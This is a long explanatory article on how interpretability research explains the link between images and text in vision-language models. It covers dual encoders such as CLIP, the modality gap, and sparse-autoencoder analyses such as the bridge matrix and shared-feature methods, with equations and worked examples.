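# How interpretability research explains the link between images and text in vision-language models

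## What has to be explained: two kinds of model and one kind of link

A vision-language model is a neural network, or several joined together, that works with both pictures and text. People use these models to search photo collections with a written query or to answer questions about a chart or scanned page. Photographs enter the model as pixels and sentences as word fragments, which have nothing in common as raw data. After training, however, a photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog" produce related patterns of numbers inside the model. Researchers call this property cross-modal alignment, where a modality is a type of input, here image or text. In this context, "alignment" means only the match between images and text, not agreement between a system's goals and human values, as it usually does elsewhere in AI research.

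Interpretability researchers study what a trained network computes by examining and changing its internal numbers (its activations). They have offered several competing explanations of how models link images and text, which is called cross-modal alignment. These explanations are hard to compare partly because they concern two kinds of model, and "linked" means something different in each.

### Dual encoders

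A dual encoder consists of two networks connected only through their outputs. One takes an image, the other takes a text, and each produces a single vector called an embedding. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained both networks on them from scratch.

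Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs. The image network turns each image into a vector, and the text network does the same for each caption. A linear projection maps each set of vectors into a joint space, and rescaling gives every vector length one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing every image with every caption gives an N × N table of similarities, in which N entries belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to mismatched pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

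Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image-to-text half of this contrastive loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image, $y_j$ the embedding of the j-th caption, and $\tau$ a learned number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i. A second term does the same for the right image given a caption, and the full loss is the average of the two.

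At a low temperature, small differences in angle have a large effect on a caption's probability. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01 during training (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*). At 0.07, a caption that leads a rival by 0.1 in cosine similarity is about four times as probable. At 0.01, the same lead makes it about 22,000 times as probable.

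Radford and colleagues had first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of a caption. They switched to having it pick out the right caption as a whole because the model learned much more efficiently that way. This matters for explaining the link because the loss depends only on the two output vectors. It does not compare the inner layers of the image network with those of the text network, so the two networks could in principle compute matching outputs in quite different ways.

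### The modality gap

Liang and colleagues found that CLIP, a trained dual encoder, places image embeddings and text embeddings in "two completely separate regions" of the joint space, so a photograph of a dog does not lie right beside the sentence "a dog". They named this separation the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. On 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, that difference had a length of 0.82, in a space where every embedding sits on a sphere of radius one. The same separation also appeared in multimodal models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

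*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same pattern in CLIP, the newer dual encoders SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and AIMv2, a vision-language model with a different training objective. In all four, embeddings of the same modality resemble one another, while an image embedding and a text embedding are on average almost at right angles. Researchers dispute the causes. Candidates include random initialisation and the contrastive loss itself.

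A model can match pictures to captions across such a gap because the formula above depends only on differences between similarities. If you subtract 0.5 from the similarity between one image and every caption in the batch, the numerator and denominator change by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose a photograph has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the 32,767 others. Neither similarity is high, but at a temperature of 0.01 the right caption gets a probability above 99.9%. A theory of the dual encoder therefore has to explain the margin, which is the mean similarity of matching pairs minus that of randomly combined pairs, rather than absolute closeness.

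### Generative models

A generative vision-language model writes text about an image. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes the common way to build one, which is to combine a pretrained vision encoder with a pretrained language model and then train on a mixture of vision-language tasks. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and every token enters the network as a vector. A vision-language model must therefore turn an image into a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a token vector.

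LLaVA, the model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, does this in the simplest possible way. CLIP's image network produces a grid of vectors $Z_v$, each describing one patch of the picture, and a trainable matrix W, the projector, converts them:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The resulting vectors have the same dimensions as word vectors, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the question. Training raises the probability of each token of the correct answer, given the image, the question and the answer so far. In the first of two stages, Liu and colleagues froze the image network and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers.

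The first stage is called "feature alignment", but it doesn't guarantee that image vectors end up close to word vectors. The training never compares the two. It only adjusts the matrix to make the caption more probable. A matrix that put the dog patches close to the vector for "dog" might do well, but so might one that put them far from any word vector, provided that the language model's later layers could still use them to predict the caption. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about the answer.

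Newer models keep this overall design but connect the parts differently. Gemma 3, Google's open model, takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. It averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection fits the remaining 256 vectors to the language model's width, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. In the 4-billion-parameter version, these vectors then pass with the text tokens through 34 layers, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The image network is a SigLIP encoder with about 400 million parameters, which Google kept frozen while training the rest of the model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the encoder's original training loss as a variation of CLIP's. The generative model therefore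 contains the image half of a dual encoder, with a different language network in place of the text half it learned to match.

Some models depart from this design. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token through a two-layer network. It also injects vectors from several layers of the image encoder into several layers of the language model, so that visual information does not all arrive at the first layer (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Some recent models have no image encoder. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), Harwath, Raj and colleagues studied two of these, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, in which pixels go more or less directly into the language model.

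None of these models outputs a similarity score between an image and a text, so the evidence that they link the two has to come from whether the text they write depends on the image. A low training loss isn't enough to show this, because much of a caption or an answer is predictable from the words alone. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, therefore scored the same text twice, once with the real image and once with a uniform grey one of the same size. They call the rise in loss with the grey image the visual information gain. For a small model of theirs without an image encoder, the loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 over training, but swapping in the grey image never raised it by more than 0.11, so nearly all of the improvement was in modelling language.

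The same language network behaved quite differently behind a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. Ge and colleagues tested whether the model ranked the right digit first in answers about documents, given the correct text before it. It did so for 62.4% of digits with the grey image and 89.9% with the real one, so a correct answer about a picture is not enough to show that the model used the picture. They also shuffled the image's patches. On document images, the loss was 1.75 with the grey image, 1.62 with the shuffled one and 0.92 with the real one, so most of what the model gained from the page depended on how its parts were arranged, as one would expect if it was reading.

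As they point out, a model that has come to rely on images also predicts worse when it gets a blank one, so a large total gain can reflect dependence as well as information, and the totals of two models are not directly comparable. A grey rectangle is also an odd input that no model was trained on, so they tried substituting the image from another example of the same type. The loss of the model with the encoder rose by 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the grey image, so the oddness of the grey image does not seem to drive the result.

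In a dual encoder, the link is a relation between two output vectors and can be computed from them. In a generative model, the link is the use of image information in writing text. Such a model could make good use of image vectors that resemble no word vector, or it could produce image vectors that are close to word vectors but have no effect on later layers. A finding about angles between vectors in CLIP therefore can't be assumed to apply to LLaVA without further evidence, even though LLaVA contains CLIP's image encoder.

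### Features and sparse autoencoders

Whichever model they study, researchers face vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually. The usual working assumption is that meaning lies in directions. A feature is a direction in the activation space together with a strength on a given input: an embedding might contain a lot of the "dog" direction and a little of the "grass" direction, and be roughly the sum of the two. (Papers also call features concepts, atoms or latents.)

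Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) credits the idea in this form to Elhage and colleagues (2022). Overlap is tolerable if only a few features are active at a time, and this sparsity also gives researchers a chance of separating them.

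The tool for doing so is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that somebody trains on the stored activations of the model under study. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave the version most relevant here in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For an activation vector x, the encoder and decoder are

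$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ gives every feature a score for this input. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the sparse code z. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The term $b_{pre}$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error between x and $\hat{x}$. Instead of fixing k, older versions penalised the total strength of the code, which also shrank every strength towards zero.

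A toy example of the TopK rule uses a three-dimensional space, a dictionary of four features, k = 2 and no offset. The encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the input. The photograph shows a dog with a ball on a lawn, and the caption describes the scene. Their embeddings are close, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

| Feature | Direction | Score for photo (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | Score for caption (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) |
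|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 0.90, kept | 0.90, kept |
| grass | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10, set to 0 | 0.30, set to 0 |
| ball | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50, kept | 0.40, set to 0 |
| frisbee | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.46, set to 0 | 0.50, kept |

The photograph gets the code "dog 0.9, ball 0.5", and its reconstruction (0.9, 0, 0.5) misses only the small grass component. The caption gets "dog 0.9, frisbee 0.5". There is no frisbee in the scene, but the frisbee direction overlaps with both ball and grass, so 0.9 dog plus 0.5 frisbee reconstructs the caption's embedding (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) exactly, despite the wrong label. The two embeddings are nearly identical, yet their codes share only one of two active features, because frisbee scored 0.46 for the photograph, just below ball at 0.50. A zero in a sparse code means only that the feature was not selected, and the input may still have a component in that direction.

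Real dictionaries are far larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations of GPT-4, while Papadimitriou and colleagues worked with dictionaries of about 4,000 features for embeddings of images and captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues used a variant from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n inputs, so a crowded street scene can have more active features than a picture of a plain wall. Even at this scale, accurate reconstruction alone is poor evidence that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each its own direction, but it would reveal nothing about structure.

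### Three questions in place of one

"How does the model link images and text?" can mean at least three things. The first is which representations correspond, for instance whether a certain image feature goes with a certain text feature. The second is which parts of the model produce the correspondence, meaning the layers and components that turn the pixels of a dog into that image feature and those that later use it. The third is why training created the correspondence, which is a question about data, loss and starting weights. Papers often answer the first question but word the answer as if it covered the others.

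The work of Papadimitriou and colleagues is instructive because their measurements are careful. Their bridge matrix is a table that scores every pair of features by how strongly the two are active together on matching images and captions and by how similar their directions are. They write that it "provides insight into why the model succeeds at cross-modal alignment". But its entries come only from sparse codes and dictionary directions, and it includes no layer or component of either encoder and no comparison between training runs. The table shows which representations correspond, and it can suggest hypotheses about how the encoders and training produce that correspondence.

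Evidence on the other two questions, which parts do the linking and what role training plays, looks different. Harwath and colleagues report that their encoder-free models reach the same accuracy on multimodal reasoning tasks if the early layers process each modality separately, which suggests that the early layers don't do the linking. When Ge and colleagues put the SigLIP 2 architecture in front of a language network with random weights in place of the trained ones, it extracted no more image information over 8 billion tokens of training than a plain linear layer did. Only the starting weights differed from those of the trained encoder, so this result is evidence about the role of training. Their work also shows that models can perform equally well through different mechanisms. Of two models they trained to almost the same overall loss (1.433 and 1.432), one relied more on the arrangement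 of the image and the other more on the statistics of its patches.

Evidence for a link can come from observing a correlation or from intervening on the model. Suppose an image feature and a text feature are both active whenever a photograph of a dog comes with a caption about a dog. This correlation does not show that anything in the model depends on either feature. A dog detector from a pure vision model and one from a pure language model would show the same pattern, even if the two had never been trained together, because the photographs and captions are already paired. A 2024 post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, illustrates the problem with a feature in a small CLIP model that is active on pictures of pie. The feature may contribute to the model's recognition of pie, or it may be a by-product that the rest of the network never uses. To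 find out, one removes the feature and checks whether the output changes. The grey image of Ge and colleagues is also an intervention, but a coarse one. It shows that the answer depends on the picture, but not which internal path the information took. Finer interventions act on single features or components, and they have their own difficulties.

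## First view: pairs of single-modality features connect images and text

When a sparse autoencoder breaks the embeddings of a dual encoder into features, most of the features it relies on are active only on images or only on text. A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" may then share no active features, even though the model matches them easily. Papadimitriou and colleagues accept this split and explain the link through pairs of features. In their account, one feature is active on pictures of dogs and another on captions about dogs, and the two features have similar enough directions to make the embeddings match, so no single feature has to be active on both.

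The evidence comes from work on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 that Papadimitriou and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. They ran COCO photographs and captions through these models and trained dictionaries on 600,000 of the resulting embeddings, each rescaled to length one. They compared five ways of learning a dictionary by how well each reconstructs the embeddings with a given number of active features. Sparse autoencoders did better than an older matrix-factorisation method. The BatchTopK variant did slightly better than the others, so they used it, with 4,096 features, for all the results below.

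They write embeddings and sparse codes as rows of numbers. For an embedding a, the code and the reconstruction are

$$z = \Pi(aW + b), \qquad \hat{a} = zD$$

Here W and b are the weights and offset of the encoder, Π is the BatchTopK selection rule, and row i of D is the direction $d_i$ of feature i. Unlike Gao and colleagues' version, this one adds no offset to the reconstruction, which simplifies the algebra below.

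### Most features are active on one modality

To measure how far a feature belongs to one modality, Papadimitriou and colleagues define a modality score:

$$s_i = \frac{m_i^{\text{image}}}{m_i^{\text{image}} + m_i^{\text{text}}}$$

Here $m_i^{\text{image}}$ is the mean strength of feature i on images and $m_i^{\text{text}}$ is its mean strength on text. A score of 1 means the feature is active only on images, 0 means only on text, and 0.5 means equally on both. A feature with a mean strength of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.9. Each mean covers one modality, so having more captions than images in the data doesn't by itself lower the score.

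In all four models the scores cluster at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. This count weights all features equally, but the autoencoder uses some far more than others. Papadimitriou and colleagues call a feature's mean strength over the whole dataset its energy. In their SigLIP 2 dictionary, 512 features hold about 99% of the energy and the other 3,500 or so hold 1%. (The high-energy features are also the ones that reappear when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.) When features are weighted by energy, almost all the weight is at the two extremes. The dictionaries' shared features therefore contribute little to the reconstruction.

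Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) describe the same pattern in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* and call it a split dictionary. They define this formally as a dictionary in which no feature is ever active for both an image and a text. The dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues only nearly meet that definition, but the sparse codes for a picture and its caption still barely overlap, even though the embeddings they are computed from are related.

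Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether the features only record the modality, with one group meaning "this is a picture" and the other "this is a sentence". They projected the embeddings onto each feature's direction, which gives one number per embedding, and measured how accurately that number classifies embeddings as image or text. An accuracy of 1 means the direction separates the modalities completely, and 0.5 is chance.

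Many features distinguish images from text with near-chance accuracy, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The features that separate the two perfectly tend to have high energy, but those that separate them less well still hold a significant amount. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that many directions are almost at right angles to the part of the space that encodes modality, and that these directions therefore describe content that images and text can share.

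Near-chance accuracy is a slightly weaker condition than a right angle, however. Accuracy depends on how far apart the average image and the average text lie along the direction, relative to the spread within each group. If both groups follow bell curves and their averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the best possible cut-off sorts about 52% of the embeddings correctly. A direction can therefore pass as neutral in this test and still lean slightly towards one modality, which can be enough to make a feature look text-only.

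### How a nearly neutral direction ends up text-only

A feature can be active only on text even if its direction barely separates text from images. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity rule Π and call it the SAE projection effect. The clearest account is in the article they published alongside the paper, which plots the dot products of many text and image embeddings with one feature direction. The text and image distributions overlap for most of their width, but the feature becomes active only when the dot product passes a high cut-off, and only text embeddings pass it.

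An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a feature's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 on captions and 0.18 on images, and a standard deviation of 0.04 on both. Using this feature to tell captions from images would give an accuracy of at most 60%. BatchTopK keeps only the highest scores in a whole batch, which amounts to applying the same cut-off to every input in the batch.

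| Cut-off | Captions above it | Images above it | Modality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 60% | 40% | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 740 | 0.18 |
| 0.36 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 290,000 | 0.10 |

Every row uses the same direction and embeddings, and only the cut-off changes. Moving the cut-off further out makes the feature look more like a text feature, because the ratio between the tails of two slightly shifted bell curves grows further from the centre.

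The table also suggests that the explanation is weaker for features that are active on a large share of captions. These features have a low cut-off, like the first row, so a small lean produces only a mild skew. For such a feature to be active almost only on text, its scores on text and images have to differ substantially. This fits the finding that high-energy features often separate the modalities well. The projection effect can therefore account for many of the features in the dictionary, but probably for a smaller share of the energy. For much of the remaining energy, the split seems to reflect the modality gap in the embeddings themselves.

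The encoder selects features with its own weights W and offset b, while the reconstruction uses the directions in D, and training can make W and D differ. A feature whose direction in D is neutral may therefore be text-only because the matching column of W responds to modality, even if the cut-off plays no part. Papadimitriou and colleagues are suitably cautious and only "posit" that the projection step is the cause.

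Some support comes from changing the selection rule. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares standard sparse autoencoders with one based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, scoring them against what the reconstruction still lacks. The standard dictionaries split by modality, while matching pursuit produced more features with intermediate modality scores. So the split depends at least partly on how the autoencoder chooses its features. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off, though, because changing the selection rule also changes the directions the autoencoder learns.

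### The bridge matrix

If few features are active on both modalities, the search for the link moves to pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues score every pair with a table they call the bridge matrix:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{(z_\iota, z_\tau)\sim\gamma}\left[z_\iota^\top z_\tau\right] \odot DD^\top$$

Here $z_\iota$ and $z_\tau$ are the sparse codes of an image and its matching caption, and γ is the distribution of such matching pairs. The codes are row vectors, so $z_\iota^\top z_\tau$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Its entry (i, j) is the strength of feature i in the image multiplied by the strength of feature j in the caption. The co-activation is the average of these matrices over all matching pairs.

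The second factor, $DD^\top$, contains the dot product of every feature direction with every other. If the directions have length one, these are cosine similarities, and the table is the cosine matrix. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A single bridge score is therefore

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\iota,i}\, z_{\tau,j}\right]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The bridge score is zero if either factor is missing. An image feature for grass and a text feature for cows may often be active together, but they score zero if their directions are at right angles. Two features with almost the same direction also score zero if they are never active on the same matching pair. The diagonal of the table pairs each feature with itself, so a shared feature has a positive entry there. In a perfectly split dictionary, the whole diagonal is zero.

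Co-activation depends on both how often two features are active together and how strongly, because the formula multiplies their strengths. Two features active together at strength 1 in 10% of image-text pairs have a co-activation of 0.1, and so do two features active together at strength 0.5 in 40% of pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe co-activation only as how frequently two features are active together, and Kaushik and colleagues describe the bridge score in similar terms.

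An online tool called VLM-Explore displays the results as a map on which each point is a feature. Selecting a feature draws lines to those with which it has the highest bridge scores. A CLIP text feature for bananas links to image features for bananas on a table, bananas in someone's hand and cut bananas, although the map places the text feature far from the image features. An image feature for surfboards links to a cluster of captions that describe them in different ways. These links are many-to-many rather than one-to-one.

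The tool also finds links for relations and materials, but their labels may be inaccurate. The examples for "cat sitting" include the caption "A dog sitting down on a chair staring." All three sample captions for "wooden", which Papadimitriou and colleagues list among textures and colours, mention a wooden table. The first feature may represent a pet on a chair, and the second a type of furniture. This doesn't weaken the claim that image and text features match in content, but it makes these examples less convincing evidence for the stronger claim that the features capture relations and materials as such.

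Papadimitriou and colleagues use cases like these to argue that the matrix gives insight into why the alignment succeeds. They also present the bridge score as a measure of how much a pair contributes to the joint space. This second claim is precise enough to check, because the sum of B's entries can be worked out exactly.

### What the entries add up to

Two facts follow from the definition by algebra. Both are derivations added here and not results that Papadimitriou and colleagues report.

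The first concerns the sum of all entries. The reconstructed image embedding is $z_\iota D$ and the reconstructed text embedding is $z_\tau D$. Their dot product is

$$(z_\iota D)\cdot(z_\tau D) = z_\iota DD^\top z_\tau^\top = \sum_{i,j} z_{\iota,i}\, z_{\tau,j}\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Each reconstruction is a sum of directions, so the dot product of two reconstructions is a sum over all pairs of directions, weighted by the strengths. Averaging over matching pairs turns every term on the right into a bridge score:

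$$\sum_{i,j} B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matching}}\left[(z_\iota D)\cdot(z_\tau D)\right]$$

The bridge matrix is thus an exact breakdown of the mean similarity between reconstructed images and their reconstructed captions, with one entry for each pair of features. (Similarity here is the dot product. It equals the cosine only if the reconstructions have length one. If some rows of D are shorter than one, the sum requires their dot products rather than their cosines.)

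The bridge score therefore does measure contribution, but to the wrong total. A dual encoder needs matching image-text pairs to be much more similar than randomly combined ones, so the score must subtract the similarity of random pairs.

In a random combination the image and the caption have nothing to do with each other. The average product of the two strengths is then the product of the two averages, $\mathbb{E}[z_{\iota,i}]\,\mathbb{E}[z_{\tau,j}]$. Subtracting this from the co-activation leaves the covariance of the two strengths, which is positive if the features are active together more than their separate averages would lead one to expect. The second fact is that replacing co-activation by covariance gives the margin:

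$$\sum_{i,j} \text{Cov}(z_{\iota,i},\, z_{\tau,j})\,(d_i\cdot d_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matching}}\left[(z_\iota D)\cdot(z_\tau D)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\left[(z_\iota D)\cdot(z_\tau D)\right]$$

The corrected table needs no new data, because the mean strengths come from the same sparse codes. It also works better with other types of autoencoder. Many versions, including the standard form that Kaushik and colleagues give, add an offset to the reconstruction. The mean similarity then includes the dot products of the offset with itself and with the average image and text reconstructions, so the entries of B no longer sum to it. These extra terms are the same for matching and random pairs, so they cancel in the margin, and the covariance formula holds unchanged.

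In a perfectly split dictionary, a picture and its caption have no active feature in common, so any similarity between their reconstructions must come from image and text features whose directions differ but are not at right angles. If the embeddings of matching pairs are similar and the dictionary reconstructs them well, there must be bridges, meaning image and text features that are active together and similar in direction. Finding bridges therefore adds little to what the split and the trained similarity already imply. It is more informative to see which features pair up, because the algebra doesn't require the text feature for bananas to link to image features for bananas. Nor does it require the links to be few and readable rather than spread thinly over the table's nearly 17 million entries.

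### A worked example: dogs, cars and two features that are always on

Suppose that half of all image-caption pairs show dogs and half show cars. The dictionary has six features, each with strength 1 when active. Each class has one feature that is active on its images and one that is active on its captions, and the directions of these two have a cosine of 0.6. Of the other two features, one is active on every image and one on every caption, and their directions have a cosine of 0.5. All other cosines are 0. Every feature is active on only one modality, so the modality scores are all 0 or 1.

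| Image and text feature | Co-activation | Cosine | Bridge score | Covariance | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and dog | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| car and car | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| always on, both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| sum over all pairs | | | 1.1 | | 0.3 |

The dog features are active together in half of the matching pairs, which gives a co-activation of 0.5 and a bridge score of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The same is true of the car features. The always-on features are active together in every pair, so their bridge score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the largest in the table.

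Direct calculation confirms the sums. A matching pair gets 0.6 from its class and 0.5 from the always-on features, or 1.1 in total. A randomly combined pair always gets the 0.5, but its image and caption belong to the same class only half of the time, so the class features add 0.3 on average. The mean similarity is 1.1 for matching pairs and 0.8 for random ones, and the margin is 0.3. (A similarity of 1.1 is possible because the vectors here have a length of about 1.41. Dividing by 2 turns the similarities into cosines of 0.55 and 0.40.)

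The always-on pair contributes nothing to the margin, because it raises the similarity of a dog photograph to a caption about a dog and to a caption about a car by the same 0.5. Deleting both features would leave the margin at 0.3. But the pair has the highest bridge score, so someone who ranked pairs by that score might wrongly conclude that it contributes most to the link between images and text.

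In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found features of roughly this kind in several dual encoders, where a small number of high-energy single-modality features act as biases of their modality. Whether these features distort a real ranking depends on the cosine between the image features and the text features, which could be close to zero or negative. The example proves that the bridge score can mislead, but measuring how much it does so in CLIP would require computing the covariance table alongside the bridge matrix.

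Bridge scores can also make the opposite error, missing combinations of features that affect the margin, because they depend on co-activation in matching pairs. Suppose the image feature for dogs and the text feature for cars have a cosine of 0.2 instead of 0, as do the image feature for cars and the text feature for dogs. No matching pair activates either combination, so their bridge scores stay at zero. But random pairs do combine a dog picture with a caption about a car, so their mean similarity rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The covariance table shows each combination as −0.05. With a cosine of −0.2, the bridge scores would still be zero, but each combination would add 0.05 to the margin, because pushing wrong pairs apart helps the model as much as pulling right pairs together.

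### How far the corrected matrix goes

The correction matters more for features that are active more often. If an image feature and a text feature are both active at strength 1 in the same fraction p of matching pairs and inactive in the rest, their co-activation is p and their covariance is p − p², so the correction removes a fraction p of their score. The dog pair loses half its score, the always-on pair loses all of it, and a pair active in 1% of cases loses 1%. For rare subjects such as bananas, the bridge score and the corrected score are nearly the same, so the links that VLM-Explore displays for them probably remain after the correction. The two tables can diverge for the high-energy features, which account for nearly all of the reconstruction.

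Bridge scores, with or without the correction, also rank feature pairs for rare subjects low, because they measure a pair's contribution to an average over the dataset rather than its importance on the inputs where it is active. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention a low-energy feature for yaks. If yaks appear in one image-caption pair out of 10,000, a perfect yak bridge with a cosine of 0.6 scores 0.00006, while the dog bridge in the example above, with the same cosine, scores 0.3. Both add 0.6 to the similarity when their animal is in the picture, and a photograph of a yak may match its caption through the yak bridge alone.

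The margin is also an average over mostly easy comparisons. A random caption for a photograph of a poodle will usually be about a kitchen or a street, and broad features are enough to reject it. Choosing "a poodle" over "a terrier" is harder, and CLIP's large training batches contained similar captions like these. A pair of features that separates animals from furniture can account for most of the average margin without helping to distinguish poodles from terriers. The pairs might well rank differently if the same sums were computed against the most similar wrong caption instead of a random one.

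Everything so far concerns the reconstructions $\hat{a}$. The true embedding is the reconstruction plus a remainder that the dictionary does not capture, and the remainders of images and captions can also be similar to each other. Training the autoencoder reduces the squared error of each embedding separately and does not reward preserving the difference between right and wrong captions, so even a small remainder could hold the detail that distinguishes a poodle from a terrier. Comparing the margin on the original embeddings with the margin on the reconstructions is an easy way to check how much is missing.

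With these qualifications, the matrix shows how much each pair of features contributes to the similarity that a dictionary reproduces, and the covariance version does the same for the margin. Both describe the output vectors. A dual encoder passes nothing from an image feature to a text feature, so a bridge score is not the weight of a connection in the network. Saying that features "collaborate" suggests a process that the matrix doesn't measure.

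The larger difficulty is that the sums hold for any dictionary, including one that describes the same embeddings with different features. In the example, the image and text directions for dogs have a cosine of 0.6. One can write the image direction as 0.775 times a new "dog" direction plus 0.632 times a remainder that occurs only in pictures, and the text direction as 0.775 times the same "dog" direction plus 0.632 times a remainder that occurs only in captions. If "dog" and the two remainders are all at right angles, the cosine is still 0.775², or 0.6. The embeddings, the mean similarity and the margin are unchanged, but the 0.3 that belonged to a bridge between two single-modality features is now on the diagonal of the matrix, as the entry for one shared feature.

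This second description needs three active features for each picture of a dog, while the first needs two, so a strict limit on active features favours the first. The embeddings alone aren't enough to determine which description of the model is better. Dhimoïla and colleagues, including Thomas Fel, who also co-wrote the paper that introduced the bridge matrix, argue that shared features carry the link. Nor do features have to split by modality. In *Sparse CLIP* (2026), where sparsity is part of the model's own training, most features are active on both images and text.

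## Second view: shared features carry the link

Pairs of single-modality features can describe the same embeddings as shared features, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show which description is right. To choose between them, Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a shared concept should appear equally strongly in a picture and its caption, since the two express many of the same concepts. They build this assumption into a sparse autoencoder and then check whether its shared features alone are enough to match images with captions. They conclude that shared features carry "the entire cross-modal alignment signal", but their measurements support a weaker claim.

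### Equal energy in images and text

They call this the Iso-Energy assumption. If $z_k$ is the strength of feature k, a shared feature should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_k^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[z_k^2\right]$$

Each side is the feature's energy in one modality, meaning its mean squared strength. Papadimitriou and colleagues used the mean strength instead. A rabbit feature that is active at strength 0.4 on 10% of images has an energy of 0.4² × 0.1 = 0.016 on images, so its energy on captions should also be about 0.016.

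On its own this is a weak condition. A feature with strength 0.8 on 2.5% of captions also has an energy of 0.016, and those captions could all be about trains. The training loss is stricter because it compares the sparse codes of matching images and captions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\left(z_i^{\text{image}},\, z_i^{\text{text}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss, b is the number of pairs in the batch, and β sets the weight of the new term. Two codes with no active feature in common have a cosine of 0. The codes "dog 0.9, ball 0.5" and "dog 0.9, frisbee 0.5" from the toy example have a cosine of 0.76. Identical codes have a cosine of 1 and also satisfy the Iso-Energy condition.

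Because the new term covers only matching pairs, a feature can satisfy it by having the same strength on every input. Such a feature makes the codes of all matching pairs more similar but contains no information about any of them. In CLIP, the term had almost no effect at weights below 10⁻⁴, and training always produced these always-on features at weights above 10⁻³. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest weight β that reduced explained variance by less than 0.05, which was about 10⁻⁴. They saw no always-on features at that weight.

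### A test with a known answer

A loss that rewards shared features might produce them even when the embeddings contain none. To check this, Dhimoïla and colleagues generated artificial embeddings from dictionaries they designed, with similarities distributed much as in CLIP. Each concept had clearly different directions for images and text in one dataset, and practically the same direction for both (a cosine of 0.999) in the other.

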